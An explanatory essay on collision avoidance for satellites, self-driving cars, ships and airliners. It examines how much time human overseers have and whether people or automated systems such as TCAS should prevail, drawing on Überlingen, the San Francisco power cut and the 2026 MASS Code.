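WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026) reports that Starlink satellites encountered about 650 other manoeuvring satellites in 2026, and that only about half of their operators shared flight paths. Over six months, SpaceX recorded about 164,000 close approaches within four hours of another satellite's unannounced manoeuvre, or about 900 a day, though many of them may have been at a safe distance. This suggests that late, unannounced manoeuvres are routine, and that the 2025 case was unusual for how close the satellites came.

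*SpaceXAI's Plan To Deal With Starlink Collisions Is Facing An International Obstacle* (Sayers, 2026) reports that Chinese and Russian organisations are particularly unlikely to share information, but that some in the United States, Europe and Japan don't share it either. Political rivalry is a likely reason. In October 2025, China and NASA cooperated for the first time to avoid a collision, and each shared only what it had to.

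A shared file can also be wrong. SpaceX has received ephemerides in which a satellite in a stable circular orbit appears to be falling back to Earth. Others drift steadily away from the satellite's real path or understate the uncertainty. Understated uncertainty is especially dangerous for automatic systems. In the table at the start of this section, halving the typical error reduces the collision probability from 1 in 18,000 to 1 in 54 million. If the smaller error is false, the software will dismiss a conjunction it should have acted on.

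Newly launched satellites create another gap, because the Space Defense Squadron can take from one day to several weeks after a launch to catalogue them and begin screening them. SpaceX releases its own satellites at about 300 km, where there is little other traffic, but some operators launch directly into orbits that others already use.

### A million small risks

Even a successful dodge leaves some chance of a collision, because the forecast is never exact. Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, told Pultarova that a manoeuvre typically reduces the probability to about one in a million. That is negligible for a single conjunction, but Lewis expects Starlink to reach a total of a million manoeuvres as early as June 2027, and possibly to make more than a million a year by 2030.

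If each manoeuvre leaves a risk of one in a million, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one collision after a million manoeuvres is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

The result depends heavily on the risk that remains after a manoeuvre. SpaceX's satellites now manoeuvre when the probability of collision exceeds 3 in 10 million, and they look for a path below that limit. A remaining risk of one in a million would be more than three times the limit. Lewis's figure is therefore probably too high for recent manoeuvres, though it may fit earlier ones made under a looser threshold.

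| Risk left after each manoeuvre | Expected collisions in a million manoeuvres | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 1 | 63% |
| 3 in 10 million | 0.3 | 26% |
| 3 in 100 million | 0.03 | 3% |

The risks aren't fully independent either, because a solar storm or a software fault could make thousands of forecasts wrong at the same time. This dependence wouldn't change the expected number of collisions, but it would make them more likely to happen together, which raises the chance of having none at all. If Sgobba is right that the calculated probabilities are highly inaccurate, all three rows are only rough guides.

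Lewis's point isn't a reason for satellites to dodge less. An operator that ignored 10,000 conjunctions, each with a collision probability just under 1 in 10,000, would also have about a 63% chance of a collision. In a very large fleet, individually negligible risks add up whether or not the satellites move, which is a good reason for SpaceX to use a strict threshold. Space Daily's *In 2018, low Earth orbit still had months of margin* (2026) reports an estimate that, if satellites stopped dodging altogether, a catastrophic collision would have taken about 164 days to occur in 2018 but only about 5.5 days in 2025.

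As with aircraft, doubling the number of satellites in an altitude band roughly quadruples the number of possible encounters, and SpaceX has applied to expand Starlink to 100,000 satellites. Lewis thinks the only safe way to run several large fleets is to keep their orbits apart, so that they rarely have to dodge one another. But the first company to occupy an altitude would then keep everyone else out, and China's Thousand Sails network already plans to use some of the same region as Starlink.

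## How much can a human overseer do in the time available?

The time available for human oversight ranges from days for a satellite to less than a second for a car. In that time, a person has to notice the danger, understand it, decide what to do and act, and the vehicle then has to move out of the way. People sometimes know things the system doesn't, but studies of drivers, pilots and remote staff show that they often respond late, weakly or wrongly.

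### How much time is left for a person?

To find the person's share, start from the time until the closest point of approach and subtract the time that the vehicle needs.

Suppose an airliner's pilot receives an advisory to climb 25 seconds before meeting an intruder at the same altitude, and needs 400 feet of separation. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) calculate that a level aircraft takes 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute at the standard acceleration. It gains about 40 feet in that time and needs another 14.5 seconds to climb the remaining 360. The manoeuvre takes nearly 18 of the 25 seconds, which leaves the pilot about 7 seconds to respond, 2 more than TCAS allows for.

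In the three-ship example, the closest point of approach is ten minutes away. If the own ship slows to half speed after a delay of s seconds, it will pass the intruder at a distance of

(4,450 − 6s) / √13 metres

The officer has about three minutes to choose the safer turn, because its passing distance falls below half a nautical mile after 185 seconds. The turn to the east would still clear the intruder after nearly seven minutes, but it would hit the third ship.

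| Situation | Time until closest approach | Time the vehicle needs | Time left for a person | Time a person takes | Realistic human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car at 108 km/h, obstacle 70 m ahead | 2.3 s | 1.4 s to swerve | 0.9 s | About 2 s | Setting limits in advance |
| Airliner, advisory to climb | 25 s | 18 s to gain 400 feet | 7 s | 5 s if prompt | Flying or refusing the advisory |
| Ship, intruder crossing | 10 min | 7 min if it slows to half speed | 3 min | 1 to 2 min | Approving or intervening |
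| Satellite, late warning | 5 h | 45 min for half an orbit | About 4 h | An hour or more | Approving |

The two-second figure for the driver comes from a simulator study. The times for the ship's officer and the satellite analyst are rough estimates. The analyst's four hours don't help if the warning has to wait for the next screening.

A person usually has time to approve a satellite's manoeuvre, and often a ship's. A pilot can follow or refuse a collision-avoidance advisory, but has no time to work out a better one. In a car, people can control an emergency manoeuvre only beforehand, by limiting when the system may brake or steer and where the car may drive.

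### Taking back control of a car

Louw, Markkula and colleagues (2017), in *Coming Back into the Loop*, tested 75 drivers in a moving simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway at 70 mph. For 100 seconds at a time, the researchers covered the road with a grey "fog", gave the driver a mental task, or did both, while one group watched a clear road. Then the full view returned, and a flashing yellow symbol prompted the driver to check the road and take over if necessary.

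This happened six times per drive. On two of those occasions, the car ahead braked hard three seconds after the symbol appeared, and a collision followed unless the driver acted within another three seconds. The average times below run from the moment the symbol appeared:

| During automated driving | Driver took over after | Driver began to avoid the car after |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 3.7 s | 5.0 s |
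| Clear road, repeating numbers aloud | 4.1 s | 4.9 s |
| Light fog | 4.1 s | 4.7 s |
| Heavy fog, answering quiz questions | 4.4 s | 5.0 s |
| Heavy fog | 4.5 s | 5.1 s |

Drivers who had seen less of the road took over later, but all five groups began to avoid the car ahead at about the same time, roughly two seconds after it braked. Many drivers touched the wheel or the brake before doing anything about the danger. A quick take-over therefore shows that the driver has responded to the alert, but not that they understand the traffic.

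Of the 124 cases that Louw and colleagues could analyse, 16 ended in a collision with the car ahead. All 16 happened in the driver's first emergency and involved drivers who only braked. None of the 88 who steered, with or without braking first, hit the car ahead.

This seems to favour steering, but the results don't show how the steering would have affected traffic in the next lane. The cases the researchers excluded are worrying here. In 13, the driver turned the wheel while taking over and the car then drifted into another lane, with no clear steering afterwards. In another 11, the driver steered while braking so hard that the car skidded.

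People cope better with more warning. In *Engaging with Highly Automated Driving*, Louw, Merat and Jamson gave 16 young drivers 6.5 seconds to avoid a stationary vehicle after a minute of automated driving, and nobody hit it. But the drivers began to steer later than when they had been driving themselves, even if they had been watching the road, and then swerved more sharply. When they could choose a lane, they followed the vehicle ahead in 96% of cases. In the lorry example, the driver behind also follows the vehicle ahead, which leads to a collision.

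The automated periods in both experiments lasted less than three minutes, so neither shows what happens after hours of uneventful monitoring. The drivers also met similar events several times, while a real driver may go years between such emergencies. In the larger study, there were no collisions in the second emergency, which suggests that the drivers learned from the first.

### What can a person know that the system doesn't?

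A person can be most useful when they have information from a source other than the system's sensors. In the Aeolus encounter, ESA's staff learned by email that SpaceX did not plan to move its satellite, which they could not have found out from any orbit forecast. A ship's officer may know that the local ferries always keep clear, or may have agreed by radio to pass another ship on the unusual side.

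Pilots sometimes have information about nearby traffic that the collision-avoidance system (TCAS) lacks. American crews should normally follow every TCAS advisory, but they may decline if they judge that complying would endanger the flight, or if they can definitely see the intruder and stay clear of it. For example, when two airliners are approaching parallel runways, one may receive a TCAS advisory to climb, which would mean abandoning the landing. If its pilot can see the other aircraft and knows that it is heading for the other runway, the advisory is probably unnecessary.

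A person may also doubt a faulty sensor's readings. During the domino effect over Europe, a 737 pilot with a clear view might have noticed that the A320 with the faulty transponder was flying level. But small differences in height are hard to judge by eye from several miles away, and the pilot would have had only seconds to decide that the instrument was wrong.

### Do pilots follow their advisories?

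Pilots decide whether to follow an advisory, so radar records show how they use the few seconds they have. *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories* (Londner and Moss, 2017) examines 80,955 US encounters that began with an advisory to climb or descend. It counts a pilot as responding if the aircraft reached a vertical speed of at least 400 feet per minute in the advised direction within 15 seconds. This is a lenient test, since the advisory calls for 1,500 feet per minute.

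| Encounters | Pilots who responded |
|---|---|
| All | 56% |
| Without approaches to parallel runways | 62% |
| Advisory to reverse a climb or descent, not on parallel approaches | 47% |
| Advisory to reverse a climb or descent, on parallel approaches | 7% |

Many of the pilots who did nothing were probably right, especially on parallel approaches, since most advisories in the United States occur during normal, safe flying. But pilots could become so used to unnecessary advisories that they ignore a necessary one.

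Londner and Moss simulated nearly 4 million encounters, most of them far more dangerous than those in the radar records. The estimated collision risk was lower when they gave every pilot who received a climb or descend advisory the same average chance of responding than when they used the chance observed in each type of encounter, because pilots were less likely to respond in the encounters where responding would have helped most. A simulation that uses only the average therefore makes TCAS look safer than it is.

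European results look worse, partly because the test is stricter. *TCAS Needs Your Help!* (December 2020), by the international pilot and controller federations IFALPA and IFATCA, reported that pilots followed only 38% of advisories correctly and manoeuvred in the opposite direction in 34% of cases. The figures come from the first edition of the EUROCONTROL study by Michalski and Drozdowski, which used a year of radar data from the busiest European airspace.

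The original method compared each aircraft's vertical speed with a fixed standard, starting eight seconds after the advisory. If an aircraft climbing at 1,500 feet per minute is told to descend, it will only just have stopped climbing by then, even if its pilot responds exactly as TCAS expects. A pilot who responds one second later will still be climbing, and could appear to be disobeying.

Michalski and Drozdowski added a second method, which allows the pilot five seconds to react and limits how fast the aircraft can change its vertical speed. However, FlightGlobal reports that the share of correct responses to climb and descend advisories never exceeded 30%, and that the share of responses opposite to the advisory reached 22%. Aircraft passed each other at greater vertical distances when their pilots followed the advisory correctly.

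Manoeuvring opposite to a TCAS advisory can be worse than not responding if the intruder also has TCAS, and the pilot has little time to recover. TCAS changed or strengthened the initial advisory in 169 of the European cases, and the standard simulation model allows a pilot 2.5 seconds to respond to such a change.

In *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, Pritchett and Fleming (2013) found that pilots complied fully in 68% of runs. A training programme was effective, but changes to the display of surrounding traffic made no significant difference. When the aircraft flew the advisory automatically, full compliance increased overall, but the share of time in compliance fell greatly in runs where the aircraft had to climb through the intruder's altitude.

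Airlines can also check their own flight records. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add the second European method to its monitoring service in 2025. The method includes a category for "weak responses", in which the pilot moves the right way but not fast enough. A pilot who responds too gently needs different training from one who ignores the advisory.

### Seeing only what the system shows

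Remote staff who help self-driving cars usually respond to prompts from the cars without steering them. In Austin in January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a remote agent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent wrongly replied "No", according to the NTSB, the American agency that investigates transport accidents. The Waymo then drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

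The car had correctly stopped, but human advice led it to pass the bus, which was dangerous. Nobody was hit. Six vehicles in all passed the bus, so human drivers at the scene made the same mistake, but an overseer should notice what those drivers might miss.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the office of Senator Edward J. Markey, raises the possibility that the agent lacked an American driving licence or that a slow connection was to blame. Neither explanation seems likely. The agent was in Michigan, and the agents without American licences work overseas. Waymo reports an average one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for domestic agents and 250 for overseas ones, which matters little when the car and the bus are both standing still.

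The prompt may contribute to the problem. An agent can answer a narrow question quickly, but the question directs the agent's attention to one object and implies that only one fact is missing. Waymo told the senator's office that its cars can reject an agent's suggestion, but in this case the car followed it.

A display of the system's reasoning could help if it also shows what the system left out. In the three-ship example, a screen that explained the turn only by the wide distance from the intruder would make a bad manoeuvre look convincing. The officer would also need to see the third ship's path and the time left to choose to slow down, which is three minutes.

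Overtrust is hard to detect from operators' approval records. If a system proposes a safe manoeuvre in 999 of 1,000 cases, a careful operator will approve 999 proposals and one who approves everything without looking will approve 1,000. Their records differ only in the one case where oversight matters. Managers could test for overtrust by occasionally inserting an unsafe proposal in training.

### One operator, several vehicles

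On shore, one person may watch several uncrewed vessels at once, as Ocean Infinity's operators do. Suppose an operator has six vessels, and each needs attention for three minutes in every half hour (these figures are invented). Each vessel then needs help 10% of the time. When one calls, the chance that at least one of the other five also needs help is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

If the operator finishes with one vessel before turning to the next, the second vessel could lose all three minutes that its officer would have had in the earlier example.

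The calculation also assumes that each vessel needs help independently of the others. Fog, a busy strait or a failed radio link may affect all six at the same time. Staffing based on the average workload will then provide too few overseers when they are most needed.

Robotaxi companies work on a much larger scale. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 (Waymo, 2026). This ratio works only if most cars rarely need help. All seven companies questioned by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey refused to reveal how often their remote staff intervene, so outsiders can't work out how much spare capacity those staff have.

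### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote agent that it is safe to cross, and then wait until the agent answers.

This worked for several hours. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). In a filing to the California regulator, Waymo (2026) gives this timeline:

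| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| About noon | Waymo's cars detected the first dark signals and had no notable trouble crossing |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rose well above normal, and answers took longer |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspended its service and began to park or recall cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. In over 96% of these cases, the car drove on by itself. Traffic jams, rather than dark signals or slow agents, caused some of the stops.

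A small excess of requests can produce long delays, even when agents work at a constant speed. Suppose 70 agents each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 150 arrive every minute, about 7% more than the agents can answer, the queue grows by 10 a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting and the newest will wait just over two minutes. The request rate and answering time in this example are invented.

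Waymo cars waiting for an answer from remote staff made traffic worse. Fortune (2025) reports that some stopped in the middle of intersections, forcing other drivers to swerve round them. The cars also blocked one another. Stanford CIS points out that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff handle each car separately. Aircraft systems that deal with intruders one at a time have a similar weakness.

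Emergency services were affected most. At least three Waymos got in their way, according to SFCTA, the city's transport authority. One ambulance was 40 minutes late, and cars obstructed firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold, The Voice of San Francisco reports. The surge that delayed answers to the cars had also overwhelmed the hotline for reporting them.

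Someone had to collect at least 63 Waymo cars, and firefighters or police moved at least two. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised but would not say how long its cars had blocked traffic or when it would have more staff for emergencies. Missy Cummings of George Mason University argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the episode shows that remote assistance should be regulated.

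Waymo's main remedy was to have its cars ask people for help less often. A Waymo director explains in Wang (2026), *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, that the company can now mark an area as having a power cut, so cars there no longer need to contact an agent at a dark traffic signal. A sudden rise in requests also alerts staff.

The change is sensible if the agents were nearly always confirming decisions the cars had already got right. Waymo hasn't published how often an agent stopped a car from making an unsafe crossing, a figure needed to judge how much the change reduces safety.

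### Do people have to leave the loop as traffic grows?

The argument for removing people from individual decisions is that the number of encounters grows faster than the amount of traffic, while a person still needs the same amount of time to judge each encounter.

Starlink makes about 207,000 manoeuvres in six months. If analysts spent half an hour on each, the work would take about 100,000 hours, or roughly 100 full-time staff over that period. A company of SpaceX's size could pay for this. Four times as many manoeuvres would need 400 analysts, which is expensive but still possible.

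Delay is a stronger objection to human review than cost. Starlink's satellites recalculate their paths so often that a plan could change three times during a half-hour review. The analyst would then approve a manoeuvre that no longer fitted the latest forecast. If the satellite had to keep to the approved plan, it would be much less able to respond to late changes by others.

One person can't review every manoeuvre, but people can oversee decisions that come up less often and allow more time. A few people can choose the collision probability that triggers a manoeuvre, check how often the satellites move, and change the threshold. People can also restrict where vehicles operate or stop a fleet altogether.

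The San Francisco case supports this reply, though it also shows that extra time doesn't guarantee a good decision. Waymo's staff had about five hours between the first dark signals and the surge in requests, and the service continued for almost another hour. According to The Voice of San Francisco, managers relied on overly optimistic estimates of when the power would return, and wanted to let passengers finish their trips. They had trouble recognising that the situation had changed, which the new alert should make easier.

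On 18 November 2026, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Five days later, it paused service at 4 am as a precaution before more storms (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*).

Regulators can likewise act on a record of repeated failures in one type of place, without having to predict any particular manoeuvre. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that California banned Waymo from motorways because its cars kept entering construction zones even after the company had made corrections.

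These broader decisions have their own risks. A wrong instruction about dark traffic signals could affect every car in the area, whereas a wrong answer from a remote agent affects only one. A pause can also lead to more crashes if passengers switch to human drivers, who crash more often than Waymo's cars do. And a fleet can't just stop where it is, because cars in live lanes become obstacles. During the power cut, Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. A pause before a storm is much easier, because the cars can stay in their depots until it has passed.

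## Who should have the last word when the system and a person disagree?

Fleet-wide limits leave open what should happen when the system and a person call for different manoeuvres in a single encounter. Aviation authorities had to answer that question after two aircraft collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, on 1 July 2002, killing all 71 people on board.

### The last 50 seconds over Überlingen

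A Russian Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people on board was flying west to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying north to Brussels. It was night, and both were at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles. Both carried TCAS, and one controller in Zurich was responsible for them.

*Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency, describes the conditions that controller was working in. A colleague had gone to rest, which managers had tolerated on quiet nights for years. Technicians had put the radar into a reduced mode, which switched off a visual alert that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. The controller was also guiding a late Airbus from a second workstation, on another frequency, and couldn't call its destination airport because of a telephone fault. A controller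 in Karlsruhe noticed the danger two minutes before the collision but couldn't get through to Zurich either.

To keep the two aircraft the required distance apart, the Zurich controller needed to act by 21:33:49. The instruction came a minute later.

| Time (UTC) | Distance apart (nautical miles) | Tupolev | Boeing 757 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | 9.9 | TCAS announces "Traffic, traffic" | The same alert sounds while the copilot is out of his seat |
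| 21:34:49 | 8.5 | The controller starts telling the crew to descend to 35,000 feet | |
| 21:34:56 | 7.1 | TCAS issues an advisory to climb, just as the pilot starts to descend | TCAS issues an advisory to descend |
| 21:34:59 | 6.5 | The copilot points out the advisory, and the captain replies, "He is guiding us down" | The pilot has begun to descend |
| 21:35:03 | 5.7 | The controller repeats the instruction | |
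| 21:35:10 | 4.3 | The aircraft is descending at about 1,900 feet per minute | TCAS issues an advisory to descend faster, and the pilot complies |
| 21:35:19 | 2.5 | | The crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller doesn't hear it |
| 21:35:24 | 1.5 | TCAS issues an advisory to climb faster, and the copilot points it out again | |
| 21:35:32 | 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet | |

The Tupolev crew had been following the 757 on their TCAS display for more than a minute, and the controller's instruction seemed to settle what they should do. The BFU believes they would have followed the TCAS advisory if the instruction hadn't come first. The copilot who questioned the descent had no official duties on that flight, and the captain was the airline's chief pilot. The controller then told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left, so the captain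 searched the wrong part of the sky.

The controller could not see the advisories. The 757's crew could report their advisory only by radio, and the frequency was busy until 23 seconds after the advisory sounded. When they reported it, the Airbus was calling on the other frequency. The controller had already seen the Tupolev begin to descend, considered the problem solved and turned back to the Airbus.

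The version of TCAS then in use could reverse its advisories only if the aircraft were already more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the 757 were descending at almost the same rate, and eight seconds before the collision they were still within 100 feet of each other vertically.

### Two solutions that each worked alone

BFU concludes that the controller's instruction, although late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not issued any advisories. The Tupolev lost about 1,100 feet before the collision, so it would have passed that far below a 757 that stayed level. The other figures below assume the standard response to an advisory, with a five-second delay and then 1,500 feet per minute, over the 36 seconds that were left:

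| | 757 stays level | 757 follows its advisory to descend |
|---|---|---|
| Tupolev follows the controller and descends | About 1,100 feet apart | Collision |
| Tupolev follows its advisory and climbs | About 740 feet apart | About 1,470 feet apart |

(In practice, TCAS would have weakened the advisories before the aircraft were 1,470 feet apart.) Only one of the four combinations ends in a collision, the one in which one crew followed the controller and the other followed TCAS.

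The choice of which aircraft should descend was close to arbitrary. The 757 was flying about 50 feet lower than the Tupolev, so TCAS told it to descend. The controller happened to tell the Tupolev to descend. If the controller had picked the 757 instead, the instruction would have matched the TCAS advisory. When two aircraft are at almost the same height, a controller who can't see the advisories and tells one of them to descend will contradict TCAS about half the time.

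### The near miss over Japan

The same conflict had arisen 17 months earlier. On 31 January 2001, a Japan Airlines Boeing 747 with 427 people on board nearly collided with a DC-10 of the same airline. According to the Aviation Safety Network, a controller mistakenly told the 747 to descend instead of the DC-10. TCAS then advised the 747 to climb and the DC-10 to descend.

SKYbrary's *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001* describes how the DC-10's crew followed their advisory while the 747's crew followed the controller, so both aircraft descended. According to SKYbrary, the 747's pilot chose to descend because he could see the DC-10's vapour trail, judged that descending would resolve the conflict, and assumed that the controller had taken the whole traffic situation into account. He could not have known from any of this that the DC-10 was about to descend too.

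The aircraft passed 20 to 60 m apart vertically and no more than 165 m apart horizontally. The 747 crew had helped to create the danger by overriding TCAS. Their last-moment manoeuvre prevented a collision, but 100 people on board were injured.

Investigators identified the conflict more than a year before the Überlingen collision. Their interim report named the manoeuvre against the advisory as one of the causes and called for a study of how pilots react to collision warnings, according to The Japan Times' *JAL near-collision report released* (2001). The final report came out on 12 July 2002, eleven days after Überlingen, and Japan's transport ministry recommended that pilots put TCAS ahead of controllers.

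### Why pilots now follow the advisory

Before 2002, pilots could find support for following either the advisory or the controller. The international procedures left them free to use their "best judgement and full authority" in resolving a conflict. The Tupolev's operating manual prohibited any manoeuvre opposite to an advisory, but it also described air traffic control as the main means of avoiding collisions. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller came first. None of the Tupolev's crew had practised with TCAS in a simulator.

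FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that the investigators criticised Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic company, most widely, and that Skyguide accepted criticism of its training and safety management. Better staffing would have prevented this collision, but it would not have settled what pilots should do the next time a controller and TCAS disagreed.

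In October 2002, BFU recommended that pilots follow the TCAS advisory whether a contrary instruction comes before, during or after it. One reason was that checking with the controller could use up the seconds needed for the manoeuvre. Another was that, with the aircraft closing at about 710 knots in the dark, neither crew could have judged the other's height or distance by eye until the last few seconds. BFU accepts that the pilot must have the final decision in principle, but argues that in this situation the pilot has "no better basis" for it than TCAS provides.

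The European Union's rules of the air now require pilots to follow an advisory immediately, even if it contradicts a controller's instruction. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

A pilot may still refuse an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall, windshear or the ground take priority over TCAS. TCAS also stops advising climbs and descents within about 1,000 feet of the ground. The Japanese case is a reason to be careful with the American exception for pilots who can see the intruder, because the 747's pilot could see the DC-10 in daylight and still misjudged what it would do.

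A pilot may decline to follow the advisory but may not manoeuvre in the opposite direction, because that would work against the joint manoeuvre. In the earlier head-on example, doing nothing while the other aircraft climbs still leaves 500 feet of separation, but climbing as well leaves none.

### How far does the lesson reach?

Überlingen is weak evidence that TCAS resolves conflicts better than a controller does, since both gave instructions that would have worked. A rule that put the controller first would also have prevented the collision if both crews had obeyed it, because the controller had not told the 757 to descend and it would have stayed level. Over Japan, the DC-10 was cruising at 37,000 feet and the two aircraft passed at about 35,500, so the 747 would probably have passed well below the DC-10 if the DC-10 had held its height.

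There are still good reasons to give TCAS priority over the controller. It deals with both aircraft, and it works when the controller is distracted or has named the wrong aircraft. If two aircraft really are about to collide, the controller has usually missed something, so this is a bad time to rely on the controller's picture of the traffic. A controller can also stop giving instructions once a pilot reports an advisory, whereas TCAS can't take account of radio instructions.

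These reasons held because the two systems had exchanged messages to make their advisories compatible, only seconds remained, and the people had no better information. Ships exchange no such messages, and an officer may have several minutes and be able to see a vessel that the software has left out. In the three-ship example, a rule that the system always prevails would have caused a collision.

A car has no more time to avoid a collision than an airliner does, but its system does not normally coordinate with the car behind. The case for letting the system act without approval rests only on the shortage of time, and does not show whether the manoeuvre suits the driver behind.

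### The case for a human veto

The argument for letting a person overrule any collision-avoidance system begins with the fact that no system accounts for everything. TCAS, for example, can't detect an aircraft without a transponder.

The argument also depends on the person knowing the missing fact and having time to act on it. ESA's staff had both the knowledge and the time in the Aeolus encounter. A driver rarely has the time in an emergency, so being able to overrule the system is worth very little then.

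The weakest premise in the case for giving people the last word is that they can tell when they know better than the system. The 747's pilot and the Tupolev's captain both had sensible reasons to be confident. The BFU says the captain's decision was understandable from his point of view, since the controller sounded urgent and had twice mentioned the other traffic. Neither pilot knew what the other crew had been told to do, and nothing in the cockpit warned them that they lacked this information.

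Another argument for a veto is that a person whom the law holds responsible for a vehicle should be able to control it. The Nautical Institute's *MASS* describes the authority of a ship's master as "supreme and overriding", and argues that no two emergencies are the same and that each needs human judgement. The responsibility argument holds even if vetoes don't make ships safer on average. But it only shows that authority and responsibility belong together, and lawmakers could also unite them by making the manufacturer or operator responsible and removing the veto.

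### The case against

The argument for giving the system the last word is that people will sometimes override a correct manoeuvre and, as BFU points out, usually have no better information than the system in the last seconds. Even a small rate of wrong overrides matters when the system is reliable.

Suppose that a system chooses the wrong manoeuvre in one emergency out of 1,000. The overseer catches nine out of ten of these errors, but also wrongly overrides one correct manoeuvre in every 100. (These figures are invented.)

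| How often the system is wrong | Errors the overseer corrects in 10,000 emergencies | Errors the overseer adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 100 |
| 1 in 20 | 450 | 95 |

With the better system, the veto causes about eleven times as many errors as it prevents, even though the overseer is right 99% of the time. With the worse system, the same overseer's veto prevents nearly five times as many errors as it causes. A veto can therefore be valuable when a system is new and become harmful as the system improves, unless the overseer improves too. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, and nobody has measured these error rates for most systems. In the European radar records, though, many pilots manoeuvred against their advisories, which suggests that wrong overrides aren't rare.

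The last premise is that others rely on the manoeuvre. When the 757's TCAS selected a descent, it had coordinated with the Tupolev's TCAS so that the Tupolev would not descend. The Tupolev's crew, unaware of this coordination, descended. The 757's crew did everything correctly, but their descent kept them level with the aircraft they were trying to avoid. BFU says that from then on the outcome "was left to chance". Overriding one half of a coordinated manoeuvre invalidates the forecast behind the other half, and so can make someone else's safe response dangerous.

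The best argument against a veto is that it can mislead another crew that is counting on the manoeuvre. This doesn't apply when a satellite dodges a piece of debris, because no other crew is relying on the burn if the operator cancels it.

Refusing to act is also less safe in some settings than in others. If one airliner's pilot ignores an advisory, the other aircraft will usually still move. But if a satellite operator has agreed to move to avoid a close approach, the other operator is deliberately not manoeuvring, so cancelling the move leaves both satellites on their original paths. The same problem arises when a ship that has to give way doesn't. With satellites and ships, an operator who wants to override the system needs to tell the other side early enough for it to act.

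Coordination doesn't help if both systems are working from the same false data. A person who can see that an instrument is wrong may then be the only independent check. That is a good reason to keep the exception for an advisory that would endanger the aircraft, but it doesn't justify letting pilots choose a direction for themselves.

### What the rules say in late 2026

The rules for different vehicles divide authority and responsibility in different ways:

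| Vehicle | Who may override the system | Who must watch | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner | The pilot, if the advisory would endanger the aircraft, but never by manoeuvring the opposite way | The pilots | The pilot in command |
| Autonomous cargo ship | The crew or remote operators, with the master in overall command | The crew or remote operators | The master, on board or ashore |
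| Car with driver assistance | The driver | The driver, all the time | The driver |
| Car that drives itself under set conditions | The driver, by taking back control | The system, though it may ask the driver to take over | Not the driver while the system is driving |

On the Airbus airliners whose autopilot can fly an advisory, the pilot can still disconnect the autopilot and remains responsible for the flight. Under American guidance from 2001, which BFU quotes, a crew that doesn't respond to an advisory takes responsibility for keeping the aircraft safe.

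Under the European rules, when an aircraft leaves its assigned path to follow an advisory, the controller stops being responsible for keeping it apart from other aircraft affected by the manoeuvre. This is fair to the controller, who didn't choose the manoeuvre and may not know about it. But until the controller resumes that responsibility, those other aircraft depend on their own crews and TCAS.

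At sea, the main text is the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), a voluntary code that the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, adopted in May. It took effect on 1 July. IMO expects a mandatory version by July 2030, to come into force in January 2032 (*New international framework will regulate ships*, 2026). Experience with the voluntary code will guide the mandatory one, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026). The voluntary code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, although IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller ones as far as practicable. Many of the small uncrewed vessels now working near coasts are below that size.

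The code puts a human master in charge of every autonomous ship, whatever the software is doing. The master may be ashore, but must be on board if anybody else is. Several masters may take turns during a voyage, but only one is responsible at any time. An override must be simple, work immediately and be independent of the system it controls. Control must not be possible from two places at once, which would prevent a remote operator and an officer on board from sending a ship in different directions.

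It also includes a duty to third parties. Action to avoid a collision should not create another intolerable risk to the ship, other ships or the environment. The turn in the three-ship example would break this rule.

The code is less convincing on how much time people need. It calls for crew and remote operators to be ready to take over at all times and to have "ample time" to understand the situation, but gives no figure. It also allows one workstation to show alerts from several ships, with a way to pass some of them to another workstation. The people who approve each ship will have to decide how many ships one operator can safely watch.

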